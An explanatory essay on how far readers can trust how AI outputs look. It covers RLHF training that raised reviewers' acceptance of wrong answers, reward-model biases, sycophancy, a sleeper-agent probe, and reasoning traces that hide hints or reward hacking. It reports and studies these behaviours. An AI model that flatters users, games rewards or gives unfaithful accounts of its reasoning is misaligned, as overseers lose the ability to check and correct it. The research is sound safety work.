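The best model in these tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, solved an estimated 49% of the problems completely. Newer models would probably do better, but the lower half of the table is about right for GPT-5.4 on these problems. It is less clear which of its two rows applies, because the graders recorded errors and insights rather than how polished each proof looked. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, takes the pessimistic view. The first threat it lists is that automated techniques can produce plausible but incorrect arguments that are difficult to tell from correct proofs.

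A correct proof can also fail the smell test. Klowden and Tao mention the AI system AlphaProof's solutions to the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which contained redundant and inexplicable steps even though a formal check confirmed that they were correct. A mathematician who went by smell might have rejected them. Klowden and Tao also foresee "odorless" proofs, which read well enough and pass every check but give the reader little insight.

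### A sign that changed direction

A likelihood ratio can also fall below 1, which makes the cue evidence against quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found something like this in scientific writing, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They analysed 2.1 million papers posted online between 2018 and mid-2024, mostly before peer review. To identify papers probably written with AI help, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They measured the writing's complexity by sentence and word length, and used later publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough indicator of quality.

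More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. AI-assisted papers would therefore have misled an editor who had learned from older papers that complex writing was a good sign.

The study has limits, some of which Kusumegi and colleagues discuss. The detector probably missed authors who had edited the AI's text heavily, and the results are correlations. Referees may also have disliked prose that sounded machine-written, so part of the reversal may reflect their taste rather than the quality of the research. The papers date from a time when models were much weaker, so the study shows that a sign of quality can reverse, but not that complex prose is a bad sign today.

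*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analyzed 69,209 health informatics articles and found that AI-assisted writing was not simply a marker of lower quality. The two findings are compatible, because AI-assisted papers could be as good as others on average even if complex prose no longer helps an editor pick out the best of them.

### Who wrote it, and where it appeared

When the style of a text stops being informative, readers can rely on its source instead. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends this in an argument published in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (July 2026). A paper gives evidence for a view, and its authorship gives evidence about how good that evidence is. Schwitzgebel thinks a reader has more reason to take a text seriously if a respected expert chose the words than if a model generated them and the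 expert merely agreed, even if the two texts were identical. Publication in a demanding journal provides similar evidence, because it shows that several experts judged the paper worthy.

Schwitzgebel grants the objection that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but replies that readers need some guide to what to read and how far to trust it, because they have limited time and often limited expertise.

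Bayes' rule shows when each side is right. If a reader can check an argument completely, its source adds no evidence. One commenter on the Daily Nous article gives the example of the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved by using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. Anyone who can do the algebra can confirm it, so it doesn't matter that a model found it. But suppose a reader can only say that an argument looks convincing, and sound arguments are three times as likely as unsound ones to look that way (a likelihood ratio of 3). If 90% of one source's arguments are sound, a convincing one has a 96% chance of being sound. If 50% of another source's arguments are sound, the chance is 75%, even for the same text.

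This probably matters more in philosophy than in mathematics, because philosophers can rarely settle a question by checking the work. Another commenter, the philosopher Patrick Lin, makes this point and adds that people using AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. Readers then need some way to choose what to read.

Judging a text by its source also has problems. Eli Alshanetsky points out in the same discussion that nobody can publicly verify that a person wrote a text. If journals required human authorship, they would have to rely on authors' promises and editors' impressions of whether the prose sounds human, which is another judgement of appearance. Dale Miller doubts that authorship adds much once a leading journal has accepted a paper, but someone else replies that papers in such journals vary widely in quality.

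Relying on reputation also puts unknown authors at a disadvantage. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43% and 89% more papers after they began using AI, depending on the repository, possibly because it made writing in English easier. If editors favour famous names and universities because style is no longer a useful signal, these researchers could lose some of that gain. The editors would lower their false acceptance rate but make more false rejections, mostly of papers by people without a reputation.

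### What changes when models improve

One argument for judging outputs by how they look is that models make fewer mistakes than they used to. If nearly everything a model writes is correct, a person who accepts whatever looks good will nearly always be right. Checking each output would take a lot of work and catch very few errors.

The conclusion is true, but the outputs' appearance provides little evidence for it. The next table varies only the base rate and keeps the weak cue from the earlier example, where 90% of correct outputs and 85% of wrong ones look polished.

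| Outputs that are correct | Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Wrong outputs that look polished | Chance that a polished output is correct | Gain over accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,250 | 51.4% | 1.4 points |
| 80% | 2,000 | 1,700 | 80.9% | 0.9 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 95.3% | 0.3 points |
| 99% | 100 | 85 | 99.1% | 0.1 points |

The share of the reviewer's acceptances that are correct rises from about half to 99%, but it would have risen just as much for someone who accepted every output without looking. The false acceptance rate is 85% in every row, so the reviewer is as likely to accept a wrong output from the best model as one from the worst.

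With the best model, judging outputs by their appearance may even do harm. Of the 10,000 outputs, 1,005 look unpolished, and 990 of those are correct. A reviewer who discarded all 1,005 would lose 66 correct outputs for every wrong one caught. The defence therefore supports relying on the model's record, which doesn't require looking at the output.

Someone has to compile that record by checking outputs properly, and the record depends on what they check. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the *IMProofBench* questions that had short final answers, but an estimated 49% for complete solutions across the benchmark. The sets of questions differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but a user who knew only how often the final answers were right could easily overestimate how often the proofs were. Models also rarely decline to answer, so a user who moves from easy questions to hard ones may get no warning that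 the base rate of correct outputs has dropped.

The table also assumes that a better model makes the same kinds of mistakes, only fewer of them. But its developers might remove the conspicuous mistakes first. The earlier model was right 80% of the time, and 30% of its wrong outputs looked polished, so in 1,000 outputs it made 140 mistakes that looked bad and 60 that looked good. Suppose the developers eliminate all 140 of the bad-looking mistakes, and 90% of the 940 correct outputs now look polished. The model is then right 94% of the time, but a polished output has a 93.4% chance of being correct, barely more than the 92.3% of before, because every remaining mistake looks polished. Someone who was already rejecting unpolished outputs can accept more of the new model's work, but what they accept is hardly more reliable.

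How much evidence a reviewer needs depends on the stakes and on how often the model is right. In the previous section's example of a serious mistake, a reviewer should accept the code only if the chance that it was unsafe was below 1%, or odds of 99 to 1 in its favour. If the model is right 99% of the time, the reviewer starts at those odds. If it is right 95% of the time, the odds start at 19 to 1, and the reviewer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 5.2. At 80% the ratio has to exceed about 25, and at 50% it has to exceed 99. A tidy layout, with a ratio of 1.06, is far too weak in the last three cases. For the model that is right 95% of the time, passing a test that all correct code passes and only a tenth of wrong code passes would be enough, since its ratio is 10.

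## Whether training makes wrong outputs look right

A good appearance is weaker evidence when more wrong outputs have it. Developers could cause this unintentionally, because they often train models on people's judgements of which outputs are better. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works roughly as follows.

1. The developer starts with a model that has already learned to imitate example answers.
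2. The model writes answers to many prompts, and human raters choose the better answer from each pair.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

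The developer may want correct answers, but the training algorithm only receives scores, which are modeled on the choices of raters who may have missed a mistake.

### The incentive argument

In RLHF, raters and the reward models that imitate them reward outputs that look right, including some that are wrong. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including the wrong ones. It seems to follow that reviewers will accept a larger share of wrong outputs (a higher false acceptance rate). This concern doesn't assume that the model intends to deceive anyone.

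*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the third premise for an idealised version of the training. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. A trait becomes more common exactly when the average multiplier is higher for answers with the trait than for answers without it. When β is large, a few wrong answers with very high scores can be enough to make wrong answers more common.

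Suppose a model answers one question 100 times, and training quadruples the likelihood of each answer that looks right relative to each one that looks wrong. The numbers are invented, and those in the last column are rounded.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and looks right | 45 | 61 |
| Correct but looks wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong but looks right | 20 | 27 |
| Wrong and looks wrong | 30 | 10 |
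| False acceptance rate, going by looks | 40% | 73% |
| False trust, going by looks | 31% | 31% |

The false acceptance rate nearly doubles, as the argument implies, but accuracy also rises from 50% to 63%. False trust stays the same because training has increased the numbers of correct and wrong answers that look right by the same factor. Someone who accepts whatever looks right therefore gets more answers, which are as reliable as before. However, looking at an answer is now a worse way to catch a mistake, since most of the remaining mistakes look right.

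The outcome is worse if the model cannot produce correct answers. If all 100 answers are wrong and 40 look right, the same training raises the number that look right to 73, and accuracy stays at zero. False trust can also rise if convincing wrong answers score higher than correct ones, perhaps because an invented statistic impresses raters more than an admission of doubt. The harm therefore depends on how closely scores follow appearance and on whether the model could have earned a high score by being correct.

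### What reward models reward

Researchers can test the first premise by comparing the scores a reward model gives to paired answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way, most of them close to the best publicly available. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers lowered the models' accuracy at ranking correct answers above wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

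Some developers who tried to remove reward models' bias towards long answers created a bias against them instead. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model was more likely to score a correct solution above a wrong one when the correct solution was padded. Several newer models, which developers had trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, were less likely to do so when it was padded. The reward models' scores also correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of particular language models' writing.

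A wrong answer can also look right to a user because it agrees with what they already believe. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users sycophancy. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Fein and colleagues took questions whose answers current reward models could rank correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

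For each question containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers to pick from. On the other questions, it made agreement less common.

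The first premise is therefore partly true. Reward models respond to confident wording and agreement, but they also respond to correctness, which had a larger effect on most of these questions.

### A test with human reviewers

The best-known test of the whole argument is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. It compares models before and after RLHF on two tasks with reliable answers, or "gold labels".

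In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The gold label came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a competition-style problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

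Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge the outputs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew which model had produced an output, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

The training used two rewards for reading and one for programming. For reading, one reward model was trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. There was too little programming data to train a reward model, so the rule was to reward any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students matched one another.

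| Training | Human approval | Reviewers' error rate | False acceptance rate | Rise in false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general preferences | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 18.3 points |

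Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The rises in false acceptance, listed as 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary, are in percentage points. The relative increases were 59% and 62%. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the rates only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Their sampling method suggests that this left around 100 questions per setting.

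In the first setting, the readers' error rate rose by much more than approval did. If correctness stayed about the same, the readers must also have rejected more correct answers, so the outputs' appearance became a worse guide to both correct and wrong answers.

The reviewers still took care when checking the trained models' outputs. The readers used their full three minutes for both the trained and untrained models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied on their own three to five tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet the reviewer caught only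 the untrained model's mistake.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, using the gold labels and the full set of tests. Correctness then improved, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than RLHF itself, caused the effect.

Other researchers had deliberately trained a model, called a "sleeper agent", to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A probe, which is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could identify the flawed programs with a score of 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained model, and it did little better than guessing. They concluded that a method that detects planted deception may miss misleading outputs that arise by accident. That seems right, but the probe may also have failed because the model contained nothing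 like deception. A model can write a wrong program that passes easy tests without representing it as wrong.

### The re-examination

To build on this work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first reran the reading experiment with general preferences. They reproduced the training result, in which the reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the model that Wen and colleagues released as the starting point chose B in 88.5% of cases.

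A likely reason is in the code, which cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model in training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it judged that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story, so it could not check whether the argument was true to the text. In most cases the model being trained could only guess and then argue persuasively, as in the invented example where it had no way to find a correct answer.

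The paper doesn't discuss either feature. A table in an appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the trained model's inputs, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They had to replace the base model, Llama 2, with the newer Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not process texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

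A further run kept the new model and instructions but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the stories clearly affected accuracy. But the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. Chandna and colleagues attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information. This run is evidence against that, because the change of model or instructions was enough to remove the pattern even without the stories.

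The re-examination has other limits, most of which Chandna and colleagues acknowledge. They reran only one of the three settings and had little computing power. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. They did not repeat the training for that task. They also had no human reviewers. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28 answers in 100 wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those were. The invented table shows that accuracy and the false acceptance rate can rise together.

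The original authors replied in the first version of the critique (December 2025). They said the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because people with limited time cannot check a long text either. They stood by the word "unintended" because they had not prompted the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving, but they accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line. They added that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

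The first part of this reply is somewhat persuasive. A reward model without the story is an extreme case of a rater that judges by appearance alone, and the experiment shows what training against such a rater can do. But this does not explain why the model being trained should also lack the story, and the human reviewers, who had three minutes to search the passage, had more information than either model. The original paper described its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline, which now looks hard to defend for the reading task. Its finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands.

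### Evidence from more ordinary training

If RLHF generally made wrong outputs more convincing, models whose developers gave them the information they needed should show signs of it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a strong reward model and a standard set of prompts. The small model's stated confidence and its accuracy on factual questions were the same after training as before.

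Penalising long answers made them shorter but also more overconfident. At the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. A developer who tracked only length would have considered the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases like the one towards long answers, and none reported enough to rule out that one bias had been replaced by another.

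Research on sycophancy is similarly mixed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three sets of questions. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The paper's figures also show that it lowered sycophancy in four and made no difference in one, so the average change over all nine was about a quarter of a point. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned from ordinary text and example answers. The models' developers trained on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, so the result may not fully apply to RLHF.

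Different kinds of sycophancy may appear at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They found that every model defers to some extent to a claim in the prompt, even before any training on examples or preferences. Giving up a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent before that training but present in every later version.

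Something like the feared effect has happened in a commercial product. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, an episode that *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice. They doubt only that training on paid raters' choices is known to have done the same.

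### How large the effect is

The first two premises are well supported, although reward models respond to correctness as well as appearance. The third holds in the idealised mathematics and in some experiments, but its effect in ordinary training ranges from undetectable to a few points. Most of those experiments measured sycophancy or confidence. Only Wen and colleagues tested the conclusion directly, by measuring how often people accept wrong outputs.

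Their figures of 18 to 24 points are therefore the only direct estimates here, and they come from small models several generations old. The two reading figures mostly describe a model that could not have known the answer. The programming figure is less compromised, but its reward was based on two easy tests, so it may reflect training on weak tests more than training on human preferences. The size of the effect is unknown for current commercial models, and it could be close to zero on tasks that a model can usually get right.

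Researchers could measure fairly directly how preference training affects reviewers' acceptance of wrong answers. Yang and colleagues used models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Human reviewers could judge wrong answers to the same questions from the copies before and after preference training, with the models given everything they needed to answer. The difference in how often reviewers accepted those answers would be the effect of the training. Until someone does this, a reviewer who learns that a model went through RLHF has a reason to rely less on how its outputs look, but no good basis for deciding how much less.

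## Explanations and reasoning traces: persuasive, valid or faithful

A reviewer who doubts an answer can read the reasoning that comes with it, either a reasoning trace or an explanation the model gives afterwards. But this reasoning is also model output, and a reader can accept it just because it looks like good reasoning.

A model's reasoning can be persuasive, valid or faithful, and these properties are easy to confuse. It is persuasive if it leads readers to accept the answer. It is valid if every step follows from the problem or from earlier steps, in which case the answer is correct. It is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer.

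Suppose a user asks a model whether 221 is prime and adds a guess. 221 isn't prime, because 13 × 17 = 221. In each row of this invented example, the model's answer copies the user's guess.

| User's guess | What the model writes | Persuasive? | Valid? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | "221 is odd, its digits add up to 5, and it doesn't end in 5. Neither 7 nor 11 divides it. So it is prime." | Yes | No | No |
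| Not prime | "Dividing 2²²⁰ by 221 leaves 16. If 221 were prime, it would leave 1. So it is not prime." | Not to most readers | Yes | No |
| Prime | "The user thinks it is prime, so I will answer that it is." | No | No | Yes |

The persuasive argument fails because of something missing. Every number it mentions really does fail to divide 221, but it never tries 13.

A valid argument is enough for someone who only wants to know whether 221 is prime. Faithfulness matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the model again. A model that copies its users' guesses will be wrong whenever they are, and users can't tell from the argument about 2²²⁰ that it does this. Faithfulness also matters for safety, because people who oversee AI agents (models that take actions as well as answer questions) read the agents' traces for signs of harmful intentions.

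### How explanations affect what people accept

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves but knew enough to follow an explanation. They earned 25 cents for each of the model's answers they correctly judged as right or wrong.

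The study had five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. For the fourth group, a different model wrote an explanation of why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. For the fifth, that model gave reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect. The table uses the figures in the paper's appendix, some of which differ by a point or so from those in the main text.

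| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

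The table shows that people who saw traces accepted far more of the correct answers but no more of the wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points, and it raised acceptance of correct answers by nearly 14. Palod and colleagues describe both traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" because, they say, both made people more likely to accept answers regardless of correctness, but the table doesn't support this for traces.

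The paper also states, incorrectly, that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. False trust was highest when people saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that those participants had little information to judge the answer by. That is probably right, but it means that the explanations gave people some useful information.

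Two-sided explanations did no better than traces at helping people tell correct answers from wrong ones, and accuracy was almost identical. They did make people more cautious, lowering acceptance of both correct and wrong answers by about seven points compared with traces. That caution helps only when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one.

A published example suggests why they might have this effect. R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, but the other model had to find reasons why the answer might be wrong. It listed possible mistakes, such as a sign error, without showing that R1 had made any of them. Doubts like these can remind a reader to check, but they apply equally well to correct answers.

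The study is too small to settle much of this. The statistical tests compare each of the other conditions with the two-sided explanation. None compares the trace condition with the no-explanation condition, which is the comparison the paper's main claim depends on. Two of the tests on people's verdicts found a significant difference. Accuracy was lower with no explanation than with a two-sided one (p = 0.032), and people accepted more wrong answers with a one-sided explanation than with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the 15 comparisons in the table of tests. In the same appendix, the intervals around simpler estimates of both differences also include zero. For accuracy, the 95% interval runs from 2.6 points worse with two-sided explanations to 17 points better. The study also can't rule out that traces make people somewhat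 more likely to accept wrong answers.

Other experiments support the concern better. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions.

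Their own data also contain a more worrying result than the one they emphasise. After each verdict, participants reported whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Working back from the published percentages gives these counts for the group who saw full traces:

| Participant's view of the trace | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
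| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

People were much more likely to accept an answer when they found its trace helpful. They accepted almost all of these answers, including 84% of the wrong ones, though only 55% were correct, against 44% of the others. The sense of having followed the reasoning was therefore a weak sign of correctness. However, people judged the answer before rating the trace, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer.

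The one-sided explanations received the best ratings. In 83% of cases, people found them helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the real traces. But the model that wrote them had seen only the problem and the answer, not R1's reasoning.

### What readers miss in flawed reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in a model's reasoning, whereas Palod and colleagues measured whether people could judge an answer. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the conduct was morally acceptable, and its verdict. The original reasoning had passed checks by people and another model. In three of the four conditions, the researchers then introduced a fault by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction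 or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or description.

Participants judged whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 39% of cases with an omission, 69% with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but also in 15.5% of cases with no error.

An omission is probably harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to object to. The reader of the argument that 221 is prime has to realise without help that 13 is missing. Park and colleagues point out that some of the omissions may not have been real faults, since people often leave out steps they consider too obvious to mention. But omissions were also the most common fault when the researchers examined unedited reasoning from six models.

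Telling reviewers what to look for may help. When Park and colleagues gave the task to AI models, a prompt that listed the types of error raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79%, with no increase in false alarms. They did not try this with people.

The tone of the reasoning also affected how often people flagged errors. The researchers varied it by adding words such as "might" and "perhaps", or "definitely" and "obvious". People flagged an error in 50% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust in the system hardly changed. The content stayed the same, so the confident tone was purely a surface cue. The averages seem to include reasoning without errors, where flagging is a false alarm, so part of the drop may come from people flagging less overall rather than missing more of the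 real errors.

People who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning behind it. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 3.3 among those who flagged an error and 4.1 among those who missed one, close to the 4.2 average for reasoning without errors. These figures alone don't show whether people checked less because they liked the conclusion or accepted the conclusion because they noticed nothing wrong.

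The experiment also varied the verdict, which gives better evidence. The scenarios came from a benchmark that labels each one, and the verdict matched the label in half the cases and was the opposite in the rest. Participants mostly agreed with the labels.

| Fault in the reasoning | Flagged, verdict matches the label | Flagged, verdict is the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
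| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People reported errors much more often when the verdict was the opposite of the label, whether the reasoning was sound or flawed. They reported errors in contradictory reasoning 51 points more often than in sound reasoning when the verdict matched the label, and 55 points more often when it did not. For omissions, the difference fell from 27 points to 21. So a verdict that contradicts the label seems to make people readier to report errors without making them much better at finding them. Some of the errors reported in "sound" reasoning may have been real, because an argument that ends in the wrong verdict could have a weakness that the researchers' checks missed.

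Moral questions are a hard case because they often have no agreed answer to check against. But they resemble many real questions on which a reader already has a preferred conclusion. Such a reader should look hardest at reasoning that supports that conclusion.

### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

Software can rarely check whether reasoning in ordinary prose is valid, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial problems for which it can. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of each kind in each manatee, stating some quantities in terms of others, and asks how many organs there are in a marsh. The program that generates a problem records which quantities each step needs. A second program can then check whether a model's trace uses the right quantities, defines each one before using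 it and does the arithmetic correctly.

They trained small models from scratch on problems that took up to 15 operations, always with valid traces. They then tested the models on longer problems.

| Operations needed | Answers correct | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Correct answers nearly always came with valid traces on problems like those in training, but almost a third of the correct answers on the hardest problems came with invalid ones. Of those 750 invalid traces, 384 had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem. Most of the rest were too garbled for the program to interpret.

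Most of these answers were correct despite a mistake because of coincidences in the arithmetic. In 234 of the 384 cases, the model used a wrong quantity that happened to have the same value as the right one or to give the same result. In another 119, it later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are unusually common in this kind of problem because the arithmetic is modulo 23, where numbers start again from 0 after 22. In ordinary mathematics, a wrong step would more often make the answer wrong, so the 31.6% figure is not an estimate of how often correct answers come from bad reasoning elsewhere.

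In the same data, a valid trace is good evidence of a correct answer. On the hardest problems, 68% of correct answers had a trace that passed the program's check, compared with 6% of wrong answers, a likelihood ratio of about 11. Most of that 6% seems to come from a gap in the program, which doesn't check how a step combines its quantities. In one example, the model used the right numbers but multiplied the crocodiles by the lizards' bones. People who read traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.4. The tasks are very different, but the contrast suggests that checking the steps can separate correct answers from wrong ones much better than only reading them.

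In a further experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on problems paired with correct answers but with traces from other problems. The model learned to write mismatched traces, none of them valid, yet it still correctly answered 82% of problems that took no more than 15 operations. For example, when asked how many bones a shark has in a problem about sharks and bass, it wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth that ended in zero, then gave the correct answer, 11.

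The model evidently did not get its answers from its traces, which looked like working but were irrelevant. It solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems it did about as well as a model that always answers zero. Another model, trained to answer without any trace, scored slightly higher on the shorter problems, at 88%, so the irrelevant traces contributed nothing useful.

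Invalid traces can still help a model. In another version, the researchers scrambled the opening sentences of each training trace. The model trained with 30% of the sentences scrambled solved 75% of the fifteen-operation problems, even though none of its traces passed the check. The model that wrote no trace solved 25%.

Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and that their experiments don't measure whether any trace is faithful. Their models are tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and they warn against applying the results directly to leading models. The experiments do show that traces can be reliable on familiar problems and much less reliable on harder ones, even when nothing in the training encouraged the model to hide anything.

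### What models leave out

Better presentation can make a trace easier to understand without making it more faithful. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns long traces into interactive diagrams. The 18 people in their study understood the model's stated reasoning more accurately from the diagrams than from the raw text. Felder and colleagues note that the tool does not assess whether a trace matches the process inside the model.

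Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding an influence to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace would mention the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they used six types of hint, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length and apparent thoroughness would have been misleading signs of faithfulness.

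Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward during training in a way its developers did not intend. In their experiment, the model could earn reward by relying on the hints. Training made it use the hints more, but it mentioned using them in fewer than 2% of cases.

Both models are now old, and later tests have given a wider range of results. Young gave 498 questions with the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. Across all 12 models, the rate was 53.9% for hints meant to test sycophancy and 35.5% for the type of hint acknowledged least.

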